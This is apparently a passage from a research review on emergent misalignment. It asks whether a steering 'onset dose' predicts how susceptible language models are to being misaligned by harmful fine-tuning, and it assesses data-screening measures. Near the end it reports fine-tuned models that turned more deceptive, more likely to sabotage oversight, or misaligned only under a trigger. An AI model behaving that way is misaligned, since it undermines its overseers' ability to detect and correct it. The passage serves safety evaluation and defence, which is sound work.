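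Much of this damage also occurs without harmful data. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the share of extreme answers from GPT-4o to 48% and lowered the consistency measure by an average of 60%. The internal evidence is also modest. After Qwen3-235B was trained on insecure code, its final-layer activations for 1,000 character prompts varied along 10.5% fewer effective directions. This reduction was about 7 percentage points larger than with secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a point.

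Another of Costa and Vicente's comparisons is harder to explain with the second-character account. Original models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while models fine-tuned on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept those ratings high. If fine-tuning had only activated a stock villain, the two sets of ratings should have been more alike, though Costa and Vicente still allow for both kinds of change at once.

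An evaluator could combine their questionnaire with a steering sweep. Near the onset dose, a model with a real second character should give malicious answers that are consistent across repetitions, while a model that is losing the ability to maintain any character should give erratic answers, even if each one is fluent. The evaluator would need to run the same test with random vectors, because almost any disturbance seems to reduce consistency somewhat.

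Rao and colleagues found that in their experiments, rapid recovery after a few good examples largely reflected the mismatch in answer lengths, which weakens another argument for a switchable character. They also found no strong misalignment in their fine-tuned models on the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A thoroughly malicious character would presumably help with such requests as well as volunteer bad advice. They studied one model and don't dispute that emergent misalignment occurs. Their results suggest that an evaluator should sweep steering strength separately for harmful requests and innocent questions, because a low dose for one need not mean a low dose for the other.

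A character that fine-tuning creates may also differ internally from one that a prompt brings out. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist and found that the default assistant's preference direction did not predict the sadist's preferences (correlation -0.10). In Gemma, the corresponding correlations between prompted characters were typically 0.4 to 0.7. Part of that difference could come from the models, and the assistant's direction did weakly predict the preferences of a misaligned fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B (correlation 0.25). But if harmful training builds some of the character it appears to reveal, even a clean, wide dose curve in the original model describes a somewhat different character from the one that training would produce.

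## Does the dose predict fine-tuning susceptibility?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly tested whether models with a low onset dose are more susceptible to fine-tuning. Such a test would measure onset doses in many models before fine-tuning them, then compare the doses with the results of fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues steered six models, but they reported a sweep of steering strengths for only one and built their vectors from fine-tuned copies.

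The existing evidence consists of one study that steered and fine-tuned four models, and several experiments on whether steering and training work through the same directions.

### What a proper test would involve

The evaluator starts with a large set of original models and measures an onset dose in each, using the same extraction prompts, relative depth, unit and threshold. The evaluator should record these doses before any fine-tuning begins. Every model is then fine-tuned with the same few recipes, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, and each run is repeated with several random seeds. Each harmful run should also have a harmless control, such as good medical advice, because almost any fine-tuning can lower a model's alignment a little. The onset dose is then tested on how well it predicts the difference in alignment between the harmful runs and their controls.

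Some onset doses will be censored, so comparing models in pairs is easiest. Concordance is the share of pairs in which the model with the lower onset dose becomes more misaligned after fine-tuning, leaving out pairs that censoring makes impossible to rank. A useless measure would score about 50% and a perfect one 100%.

The test needs a lot of models. Four models can fall into 24 different orders, so a dose with no predictive value would still rank them perfectly 1 time in 24. For a true correlation r, the number of models that gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the usual 5% level) is roughly

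n = 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

For a correlation of 0.7, that is about 14 models. But noise in either measurement weakens the correlation that the evaluator observes:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the dose × reliability of the outcome)

If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 (invented values), a true correlation of 0.7 would shrink to an observed 0.48, and the test would need about 31 models. Even that estimate holds only if the models are independent. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated models.

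Size is the most obvious confounder. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and its misalignment after training on insecure code. If larger models also have lower onset doses, the dose could look predictive just because it tracks size. The partial correlation corrects for this:

(r_dm − r_ds × r_ms) / √((1 − r_ds²)(1 − r_ms²))

Here d is the dose, m the misalignment after training and s the model's size. Suppose the dose has a correlation of −0.60 with misalignment and −0.80 with size, and the correlation between size and misalignment is 0.67. The partial correlation between dose and misalignment, controlling for size, is then only −0.14. An evaluator who already knew the parameter count would learn almost nothing more about misalignment from the dose.

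The time needed to measure the dose also matters, because the dose is supposed to save the trouble of fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues needed three to five hours to generate and judge 240 answers from Gemma 3 27B at a single steering strength. At that speed, testing 15 strengths along one direction would take two to three days. Faster software would shorten this a great deal, but measuring the dose won't necessarily be less work than fine-tuning.

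### Three ways to score susceptibility

The simplest score is a model's misalignment rate after fine-tuning with a fixed recipe, but many models may stay near zero, which would make them hard to tell apart.

An evaluator can instead count the training steps until the misalignment rate passes a threshold. This measure most closely matches the linear model, in which the number of steps depends on the onset dose and the training drift. It requires checkpoints saved throughout training, and its values are again censored for models that never pass the threshold.

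Another option is to mix harmful examples with harmless ones from the same domain and find the smallest harmful share that still misaligns the model. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o needed about 75% incorrect data for code but only about 25% for health advice. Finding this threshold requires several fine-tunes per model and test questions that resemble the training data, because the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data often showed misalignment only when a trigger was present.

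These scores needn't agree. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA to train two versions of each of 12 open models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each version then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, and the insecure-code version wrote that it would track the person down with a gun. The table gives the gap in average score between the two versions and the last checkpoint before that gap became statistically significant, in a training run of about 40 steps.

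| Model | Size | Gap, run 1 | Gap, run 2 | Last safe step, run 1 | Last safe step, run 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | none | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | none | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | none | 32 |
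| Seven others | 4B–120B | no effect | no effect | none | none |

In the second run, the final gap and the last safe step rank only six of the ten pairs among these five models in the same order. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had the second-largest final gap but was the last to show damage, while Qwen3-235B had the fourth-largest gap and was the second to show damage. Noise may explain part of the disagreement, because a model with noisier answers takes longer to show a statistically significant change.

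A study could measure onset doses in these 12 models and use the table for outcomes, but the table isn't ideal. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and seven showed no effect. The learning rate also differed between models, so the recipe wasn't strictly fixed. Learning rate can matter a lot. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's to 3% of the default, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared.

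The second dataset, reckless medical advice, misaligned all 12 models, so using it would avoid the ties. But the correlation with size was even stronger there (0.90), so a dose could add little to a prediction based on size. Susceptibility may still be a fairly stable property of a model. For 10 of the 12 models, either both datasets reduced truthfulness or neither did, as measured by TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. With so few models, this agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

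The benchmark from Domingues and colleagues looks like a better set of outcomes because its scores are graded and don't track model size. With only eight models, though, an observed correlation would have to reach about 0.71 to be significant. One of the eight barely changed, possibly because LoRA has less effect on its hybrid architecture, which uses Mamba layers (an alternative to the usual attention mechanism). A low score could therefore mean that the recipe hardly trained the model. Domingues and colleagues also flag models that lost a lot of capability, since a less capable model can score worse without any change in its disposition.

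### Four models, steered and fine-tuned

Of the researchers covered here, only Vetter and colleagues both steered and fine-tuned several models with a consistent method. They compared harmful and harmless fine-tunes of each model to find the sparse-autoencoder features that harmful training strengthened. They picked 25 to 39 candidate features per model and used them to steer well-behaved versions of the models. The table shows the highest misalignment rate that steering with a single feature produced while at most 10% of answers were incoherent, the raw coefficient α used, and the misalignment rates after harmful fine-tuning on three datasets.

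| Model | Best steered rate | α | Medical fine-tune | Legal fine-tune | Security fine-tune |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.08% | 5,200 | 35.00% | 25.42% | 27.08% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.00% | 150 | 27.50% | 16.67% | 18.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.58% | 4.0 | 22.92% | 23.75% | 27.08% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.25% | 30 | 20.74% | 21.25% | 26.67% |

The models rank in the same order by steered rate, by medical fine-tuning rate, and by each model's highest fine-tuning rate. At first sight, this supports the prediction claim.

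The agreement is fragile. The highest rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning are 27.50% for Gemma 2, 27.08% for Llama and 26.67% for Qwen. These are 66, 65 and 64 answers out of 240, so two answers separate second place from last. In a summary elsewhere in the paper, Vetter and colleagues give different maxima for Llama (22.92%) and Qwen (24.58%), which swaps those two models.

The other two datasets fit less well. Four of the six pairs of models are in the expected order on the legal data, and three are on the security data, with one tie. Averaged over all three datasets, Gemma 2 drops from second place to last. The chance of finding a perfect match is much better than 1 in 24 when there are several outcomes to choose from.

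Model size explains the steered rates equally well, because ranking the four models by size (27B, 9B, 8B, 7B) also ranks them by steered rate. Four models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The best steered rate doesn't measure the onset dose either, because a model could reach a high rate but need a large push to get there. The raw coefficients aren't comparable between models. If they were, Gemma 3 would need by far the largest push even though it is the easiest to misalign by fine-tuning, which is the opposite of the prediction. The sweeps also started at roughly half of their top strength (2 to 4 for Llama, 4,500 to 8,000 for Gemma 3), so they could have missed the onset.

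Four points like these can show that a link isn't obviously absent. They can't do much more.

The same study also found that, within each model, the features that fine-tuning strengthened most were not the ones that caused the most misalignment under steering. The feature that caused the most misalignment in Qwen, for example, ranked only 645th by increase after the medical training. This counts against a simple link and is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering and training push the model the same way, though a small increase in a powerful feature could still matter.

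The other result comes from training on web pages. For each of 23 features, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents that activated the feature most. The feature became more active in 21 cases, but fine-tuning on these human-written documents never reliably produced coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a version of Gemma 3 that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Gemma 3 on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents, the rate reached 10.42% with acceptable coherence. So training can strengthen a persona feature without making the model adopt the persona, and whether the model adopts it seems to depend on the form of the data.

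### Blocking the persona directions

The strongest evidence that training uses the persona directions is Nadaf's finding that removing them throughout harmful fine-tuning, unlike removing random directions, cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to 0.0%. However, a score for how well the model had learned the narrow harmful behaviour also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned to give bad advice in its training domain, it isn't surprising that it gave none elsewhere. A harmless fine-tune kept a perfect score under the same intervention, so the model could still learn something. But Nadaf points out that the score uses the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two aren't independent. The persona directions may also carry more of the model's activity than the random ones did, and the experiment didn't control for that.

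In a companion experiment, Nadaf let the activations vary freely but stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% without the restriction, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour fairly well. The argument for the prediction claim treated training as writing the steering vector into one of these matrices, but training produced almost the same misalignment when those changes were blocked. A matrix can still output more of the persona when its inputs change, so training may have acted earlier in the network. If so, the minimum weight change calculated from a steering vector is a poor guide to how much training a model needs.

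Results from one model can't show a correlation across models, and training drift may vary too much between models for the steering dose to predict their susceptibility to fine-tuning.

### One starting model, many outcomes

Drake and Eberstadt show how much fine-tuning outcomes can vary for a model with a single onset dose. All of these results are for Qwen2.5-32B, and the rates for full fine-tuning are averages over its base and instruction-tuned versions.

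| Training data | Method | Misaligned share of all answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Insecure code | LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | Full fine-tuning | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | Full fine-tuning | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | Full fine-tuning | 21.7% |

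In the main comparison on insecure code, the gap between LoRA (3.4%) and full fine-tuning (0.3%) persisted across four seeds. Changing the learning rate and training for up to three passes over the data didn't produce the misalignment under full fine-tuning.

After rank-1 LoRA, the average activation shift had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction, and after full fine-tuning it was −0.10. In the linear model, the second value is a negative training drift, so the model moves away from the persona and never reaches its onset dose, however small that dose is. Drake and Eberstadt think that low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a persona that would write such code anyway. They think full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. The full fine-tune never passed 0.75% misaligned at any checkpoint, which supports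 this explanation.

The dose could still correlate with susceptibility across models for one fixed fine-tuning recipe. But a forecast has to name the recipe, and comparisons between models may not carry over from one recipe to another. With rank-1 LoRA on insecure code, the 32B model reached 10.4% while the 7B and 14B models stayed at or below about 2%. With full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the 7B and 32B models were about equal, at 24% and 22%, so a single dose per model can't account for both comparisons.

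The effect of the fine-tuning method also depends on the model and the data. Full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* that unsafe behaviour spread from bad medical advice to other topics in much the same way under LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the choice of method may matter less for bad advice.

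Steering and fine-tuning also seem to give conflicting results for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. Steering mostly made the base model incoherent, but full fine-tuning on bad medical advice misaligned it about as much as the instruction-tuned version (21.25% against 22.12%). An evaluator who took the failed steering sweep as a sign of robustness would have been wrong. However, the steering results for this pair are inconsistent. In a later run with recalibrated strengths, Drake and Eberstadt got misalignment from the base model and none from the instruction-tuned ones.

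### Steering while the model trains

If steering and training push along the same axis, applying both at once should show how their effects add up. Drake and Eberstadt's results look contradictory at first. Steering away from the persona during training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from 24% to 50%, yet steering towards it during training on insecure code instilled no misalignment.

Chen and colleagues recommend steering towards the persona as a safety measure, which they call preventative steering. They add the evil vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this works very well in ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. The method also makes the model worse at learning the narrow harmful task, and in reinforcement learning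 it can stop the model from learning the task at all.

A little arithmetic reconciles these findings. Suppose the training data favour a total shift of s towards the persona, and steering supplies a of it while training runs. The weights then only have to supply

s − a

and this is what remains when the steering stops. Take s = 2. Steering towards the persona with a = 1 leaves a shift of 1, and steering away with a = −1 leaves a shift of 3. Preventative steering lowers misalignment for the same reason that steering away raises it.

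This arithmetic would also explain why the run that steered towards the persona installed nothing, since the steering leaves the weights with less to learn. Drake and Eberstadt instead take the result as evidence that pushing a model along the direction isn't enough to cause misalignment through training. The run also used only one seed and a 7B model that insecure code hardly misaligns, so it is weak evidence against the dose as a predictor of susceptibility.

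If anything, the compensation supports the dose as a measure, since it suggests that steering and training partly trade off against each other. However, the size of this trade-off seems inconsistent across models and traits. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (making things up). Without steering, the models showed the trained trait at rates of 89–100%. With preventative steering at the highest coefficient, 3, the sycophancy rate was 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination rate in Llama was still 95%.

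Some of this variation must come from using raw coefficients, and each figure is from a single run. But in Qwen2.5-14B, the hallucination vector reduced hallucination only to 70% while cutting the success rate of harmful requests much more, from 91% to 6%. A vector extracted for one trait can evidently offset a quite different effect of training, which simple subtraction along one axis doesn't capture.

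### Different layers

Mukherjee and colleagues looked at how unsafe behaviour spreads from the topic in the training data to other topics. They fine-tuned five models on bad medical advice or bad sports advice, with many different settings, and measured the share of unsafe answers on each topic. The rates followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The slope b describes how readily the behaviour spreads. For a given pair of topics, models of different families and sizes fell on roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one model out and predicted its rates from the others, the median R² was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

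If most models share a line, they differ in broad misalignment mainly because some learn the harmful task more thoroughly than others. An onset dose would then have to predict how thoroughly a model learns the task, and it isn't obvious why it would. There were exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from sports to medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The other topics, such as cooking and home repairs, were also fairly close to the training data, so the shared line may not extend to questions about ruling the world.

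The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. From medical advice to home repairs, it was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. The slope declined with depth in nearly every combination of model and topics. If the intercept were −0.5 (an invented value), a model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions would give them to about 62% of home-repair questions with the first slope and 49% with the second.

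Steering depends on depth differently than fine-tuning does. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering produced the most unsafe answers in the middle layers and few in early or late ones, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. So the layer where a model is easiest to steer isn't the layer where training spreads furthest. The middle layers are a sensible place to measure the steering dose, but they may not be the layers that matter for fine-tuning. This comparison covers only one steered model, and the slopes under steering were noisy.

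### Shifts that are too small

Fine-tuning may also move the activations less than steering has to in order to produce harmful answers. Cao and colleagues built their vector from the shift that training caused in Qwen3.5-27B, so a coefficient of 1 adds the average shift if they didn't rescale the vector. At that coefficient, the model gave almost no harmful answers, and the rate of harmful answers peaked at 2.5. The comparison is rough because the shift from training may be larger than average on the tokens that matter, and because they didn't steer the whole answer.

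Most of the shift from training also lies outside the persona direction. The rank-1 LoRA run behind Drake and Eberstadt's 10.4% moved the activations by an average length of 88, with a component of only 15 along the persona direction. The rest of the shift may be irrelevant to misalignment, or it may partly cause it.

A full test could settle this with little extra work. For each model that becomes misaligned, the evaluator would take the checkpoint at which the model first passes the threshold, measure how far its activations have moved along the persona direction, and divide by the original onset dose. A ratio near 1 in most models would mean that training misaligns them by moving their activations about as far along that direction as steering has to. If the ratio were typically 0.3, most of the misalignment would have some other cause, and even a strong correlation between dose and susceptibility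 would need another explanation.

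## Internal measurements that use the training data

The onset dose doesn't depend on the training data, so it can't explain why bad medical advice misaligns Qwen2.5-32B under full fine-tuning while insecure code barely does. Explaining the difference also requires the training drift, which does depend on the data. Several groups have measured something close to this drift, often without fine-tuning a model.

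### Steered loss

If a persona makes a dataset's answers more probable, steering towards that persona should lower the loss on the dataset. Wang and colleagues tested this by computing the original GPT-4o's loss on each training set with and without the toxic persona feature (latent #10) added to the activations. Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice.

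They then used the change in loss to separate incorrect examples from correct ones, and measured how well this worked by the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is the average of precision (the share of flagged examples that are incorrect) over all levels of recall (the share of incorrect examples that are flagged). It was 0.82 for individual prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts.

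A perfect measure would score 1, and a useless one would score about the share of incorrect examples in the test. That share is 0.5 if the test has one incorrect answer for each correct one, and 0.67 if it includes both incorrect versions that Wang and colleagues wrote (one obviously wrong, one subtly wrong). So 0.82 is clearly better than chance, though perhaps not by much.

An evaluator can take this measurement before any fine-tuning, but the published test was easier than a real forecast. Wang and colleagues had picked latent #10 using models fine-tuned on much the same incorrect datasets. They also predicted whether advice was wrong, which a competent reader could check directly, rather than how misaligned the model would become. Their incorrect-advice datasets all caused similar amounts of misalignment, which left little difference to rank.

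### The slope of the loss

Drake and Eberstadt used the loss slope, which is how fast the loss changes as steering begins. An evaluator can estimate it with a small dose ε in each direction:

slope ≈ (L(ε) − L(−ε)) / 2ε

Here L(ε) is the loss on the dataset at dose ε. A negative slope means steering towards the persona makes the training answers easier to predict. Small doses are preferable because strong steering worsens predictions on any text and could hide a modest benefit.

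A short calculation connects the slope to the training drift. Let W be a matrix that writes into the residual stream, x its input for one token, g the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and v a persona direction of length 1. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −ηgxᵀ. This moves the output for that token along v by

−η‖x‖² (g · v)

and g · v is the loss slope for that token. All else being equal, a dataset with twice the slope moves the model twice as fast.

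This holds only for the training text. The step's effect on another input x′ is proportional to x · x′, so it may hardly affect an unrelated question. Fine-tuning also usually uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the size of the slope predicts the speed of the drift less reliably.

Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B before further fine-tuning. It was −0.52 for insecure code, −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. The slope for secure code is about 70% of the slope for insecure code, so only −0.15 is specific to the security holes. The starting slope also can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning, because both start with the same model and data, but only LoRA produced broad misalignment here.

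Their better-known result comes from the other end of training. They took the slope again after full fine-tuning on each of four harmful datasets:

| Training data | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rank the datasets identically. Ratings of how explicitly harmful the data was gave a different order, with the sports advice first. The slopes can be measured only after the model has been fine-tuned, when an evaluator can already count its bad answers, although Drake and Eberstadt describe the ordering as prospective.

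Slopes measured after training also can't replace slopes measured before it. The slope for insecure code went from −0.52 at the start to almost zero at the end, which fits Drake and Eberstadt's view that a model learns insecure coding as a separate skill during full fine-tuning. The starting slope would have been a false alarm for that run. Measuring starting slopes for the three advice datasets would be a much better test.

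The evidence is limited in other ways too. Each misalignment rate averages the base and instruction-tuned models, with only one training run for each, and four datasets would fall into the right order by chance 1 time in 24. In one counterexample, the 7B model had a slope of only 0.013 after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but about 24% of its answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt warn that slopes from models of different sizes aren't on the same scale, so this doesn't refute the ordering, but it does rule out a single danger threshold for all models.

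### Projecting the data onto a persona vector

Chen and colleagues proposed a cheaper screen based on their persona vectors. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, they found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning shifts a model along a persona vector and how much of the trait it then shows. They suggested projecting the training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets in advance. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

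projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

Here x is a prompt, y is the training answer, y′ is the answer the model would give by itself, and a is the model's activation at one layer. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer shows how far the model would have to move to match the training answer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one training answer has a projection of 8 where the model's own answer has 7, and another has 5 where the model's own has 1. The first training answer looks more evil, but the model would have to change more to match the second, by 4 rather than 1.

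Kowal and colleagues also derived the formula from influence functions, which estimate how some behaviour of a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They replaced the behaviour with the activation along v, which gives a score they call Concept Influence, and then simplified the result until the projection difference remained. One simplification drops the term for how well a weight change made on the training text carries over to a test question. For a single matrix, that term is the factor x · x′ from the calculation above. The projection difference therefore does not account for how far a question lies from the training data, and that distance mattered a great deal in Li and colleagues' experiments.

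It still works fairly well as a filter. Kowal and colleagues took four datasets (misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths solutions with mistakes) and mixed each one half-and-half with harmless examples. They scored every example, removed the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. The models were substantially less evil or sycophantic in every setting, including the maths one, even though nothing in a faulty calculation looks evil to a reader.

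Concept Influence gave the best results for Qwen's evil trait but took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples. The projection difference took 142 seconds and was often about as good as an ordinary influence function. A version of the projection difference that skips the model's own answers took 57 seconds.

This experiment ranked examples within one dataset, so it doesn't show that a dataset's average projection predicts how misaligned a model will become. Vetter and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that it does. They chose web documents that strongly activated persona features. Those documents would score high on a plain projection, yet training on them never reliably misaligned a model, perhaps because a pretrained model already predicts stories about villains quite well and has little to learn from them. The subtraction in the projection difference might correct for that, but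 no one seems to have tried it on those documents.

### Feature proximity

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) compares the data with toxic features in a different way. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so many feature directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. If two features have a cosine of 0.3, a change that adds 1 unit along one also adds 0.3 along the other. Training that strengthens a harmless-looking feature can therefore also strengthen a toxic feature that overlaps with it.

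According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues found that data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its sparse-autoencoder features lie close to toxic ones, and they used this proximity to filter fine-tuning data. Like the projection, this measure can be computed without a fine-tuned copy of the model.

The main weakness of measuring closeness between directions is that it doesn't show whether training will use them. It also gives the same value for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's own geometric distance only weakly separated bad medical advice from insecure code, so they relied on the loss slope.

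### The first step of training

Nadaf got closer to real training by computing the first update that it would make. Adam's first step moves every trainable weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. For each of 75 test prompts, Nadaf calculated

reading = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

L is the loss on the dataset, and M is the log-probability margin between a misaligned and an aligned answer to the test prompt. A positive reading means the first training step moves the model towards the misaligned answer. The reading doesn't depend on the choice of a persona direction, and it accounts for the Adam optimiser and for how well the update carries over to an unrelated prompt. An evaluator can compute it before training changes any weights.

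Nadaf trained on each dataset and measured the margins at six checkpoints. The margins' movement had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the forecast from the first-step reading, and this relationship was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375.

These correlations are across prompts, though, and some prompts have margins that move easily under any training. The readings for insecure code and for the same code with an educational request correlated at 0.99. The insecure version had the higher reading on 69% of prompts, by an average of about 7% of the part the two readings shared. So the reading mostly identifies prompts whose margins move easily, and it contains only a little information about the training data.

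The measure did worse at comparing unrelated datasets. The cosine, which corrects for differences in gradient size, was 0.0192 for insecure code and 0.0233 for ordinary harmless chat. It was 0.0316 for a scrambled version of the insecure code, in which the answers had no sensible link to the requests. An evaluator who ranked datasets by this cosine would have rejected the harmless chat before the insecure code.

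The models' behaviour didn't follow the readings either. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs, the opposite of what we would expect from the readings. These rates are low, and Nadaf had only 400 answers per run, but the results don't support using the reading to predict behaviour.

The reading may be more useful for comparing two versions of the same data. When Nadaf added a framing that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, the reading was 1.48 million lower (in log-probability per unit step) than with a scrambled framing of the same length. The gap between insecure and educational code was 1.30 million. Nadaf didn't train models to the end to see whether the framing also reduced misalignment.

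### Forecasting which questions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues used activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers to individual questions would be. They ran several hundred test questions through the original model and measured how strongly each question's activation pointed along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear regression from these measurements to the harmlessness scores (0 to 100) that the fine-tuned model's answers later received.

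On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores. It did best for a model trained on risky financial advice, where its typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average. It did worst for a model trained on insecure code, where those errors were 20.8 and 24.0 points. Activations from the pretrained model, before it was trained to follow instructions, worked about as well.

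The activations come from before training, but the regression that produces the forecast needs scores from an already fine-tuned model. An evaluator can use the method to predict scores on questions they didn't ask, but not to identify which dataset or model is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues tested it on only two closely related Qwen models, with LoRA.

A second measurement in the same study uses the training data. For each test question, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much of its activation lies in the subspace that best summarises the training prompts. Questions with more overlap later shifted in directions more like those of the training prompts, which is roughly what the factor x · x′ predicts. At layer 32, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for random directions. At layer 64, the last layer, it explained only 26%. The measurement concerns the direction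 of the shift, however, and a question can shift in the same way as the training prompts without getting a harmful answer.

### A feature that rises before behaviour changes

Monitoring latent #10 after training comes too late for a forecast, but it can detect changes that ordinary tests miss. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of incorrect data. For both code and health advice, latent #10's activation had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples (300) were incorrect, though the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligning the model took a far larger share of incorrect data.

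The feature also rose in a model that Wang and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on their main misalignment test too, but it was more deceptive than the original model and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is a good reason to monitor the feature, because its rise was associated with a real problem that the main test didn't cover.

The rise in the 5% mixtures is harder to interpret. Those models might have hidden misalignment of the sort that Dubiński and colleagues exposed with a formatting instruction, or they might be harmless, which would make the rise a false alarm. An evaluator needs a threshold for concern, and the right threshold may differ between models. Other features were less useful. The satire features changed smoothly with the share of bad data but were worse at detecting it.

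A developer could also take the measurement earlier, at checkpoints saved during training, which would leave time to stop the run. The mixture experiments varied the share of bad data, not the number of training steps, so they don't show how much warning this would give.

### Combining the dose with the data

These measurements differ in when an evaluator can take them and in what the published tests compared:

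| Measurement | Earliest time | What the tests compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered loss | Before fine-tuning | Correct and incorrect advice |
| Loss slope, start | Before fine-tuning | Insecure and secure code |
| Loss slope, end | After fine-tuning | Four harmful datasets |
| Projection difference | Before fine-tuning | Examples within a dataset |
| Feature proximity | Before fine-tuning | Data near to and far from toxic features |
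| First-step reading | Before fine-tuning | Test prompts, and versions of a dataset |
| Prior activations | After one fine-tune | Test questions |
| Rise of latent #10 | After fine-tuning | Shares of harmful data |

Almost none of these measurements compare models, which is what the onset dose is for. The closest comparison is a pair of starting slopes from Drake and Eberstadt. For insecure code, the slope was −0.52 in the 32B model and +0.024 in the 7B model, and low-rank LoRA on that code misaligned the larger model much more. The slopes correctly predicted which model would become more misaligned, but only two models were compared.

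Since the dose describes the model and the slope describes the data's pull on it, it makes sense to combine them. The following is a proposal that no published study appears to have tested. In the linear model, the number of steps to a flip is the onset dose divided by the drift. Replacing the drift with the starting slope, and subtracting the slope on matched harmless data, gives

pull = slope on harmless data − slope on harmful data

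risk = pull / onset dose

For insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B, the pull would be −0.37 − (−0.52) = 0.15. The subtraction is there because harmless data can have a large slope too. An invented example shows how the combined score could change a ranking:

| | Onset dose | Pull, dataset 1 | Risk, dataset 1 | Pull, dataset 2 | Risk, dataset 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
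| Model B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Model A is more fragile than model B if we consider only the dose. The combined score also puts model A at greater risk from dataset 2, but it puts model B at greater risk from dataset 1, which barely pulls model A toward the misaligned persona.

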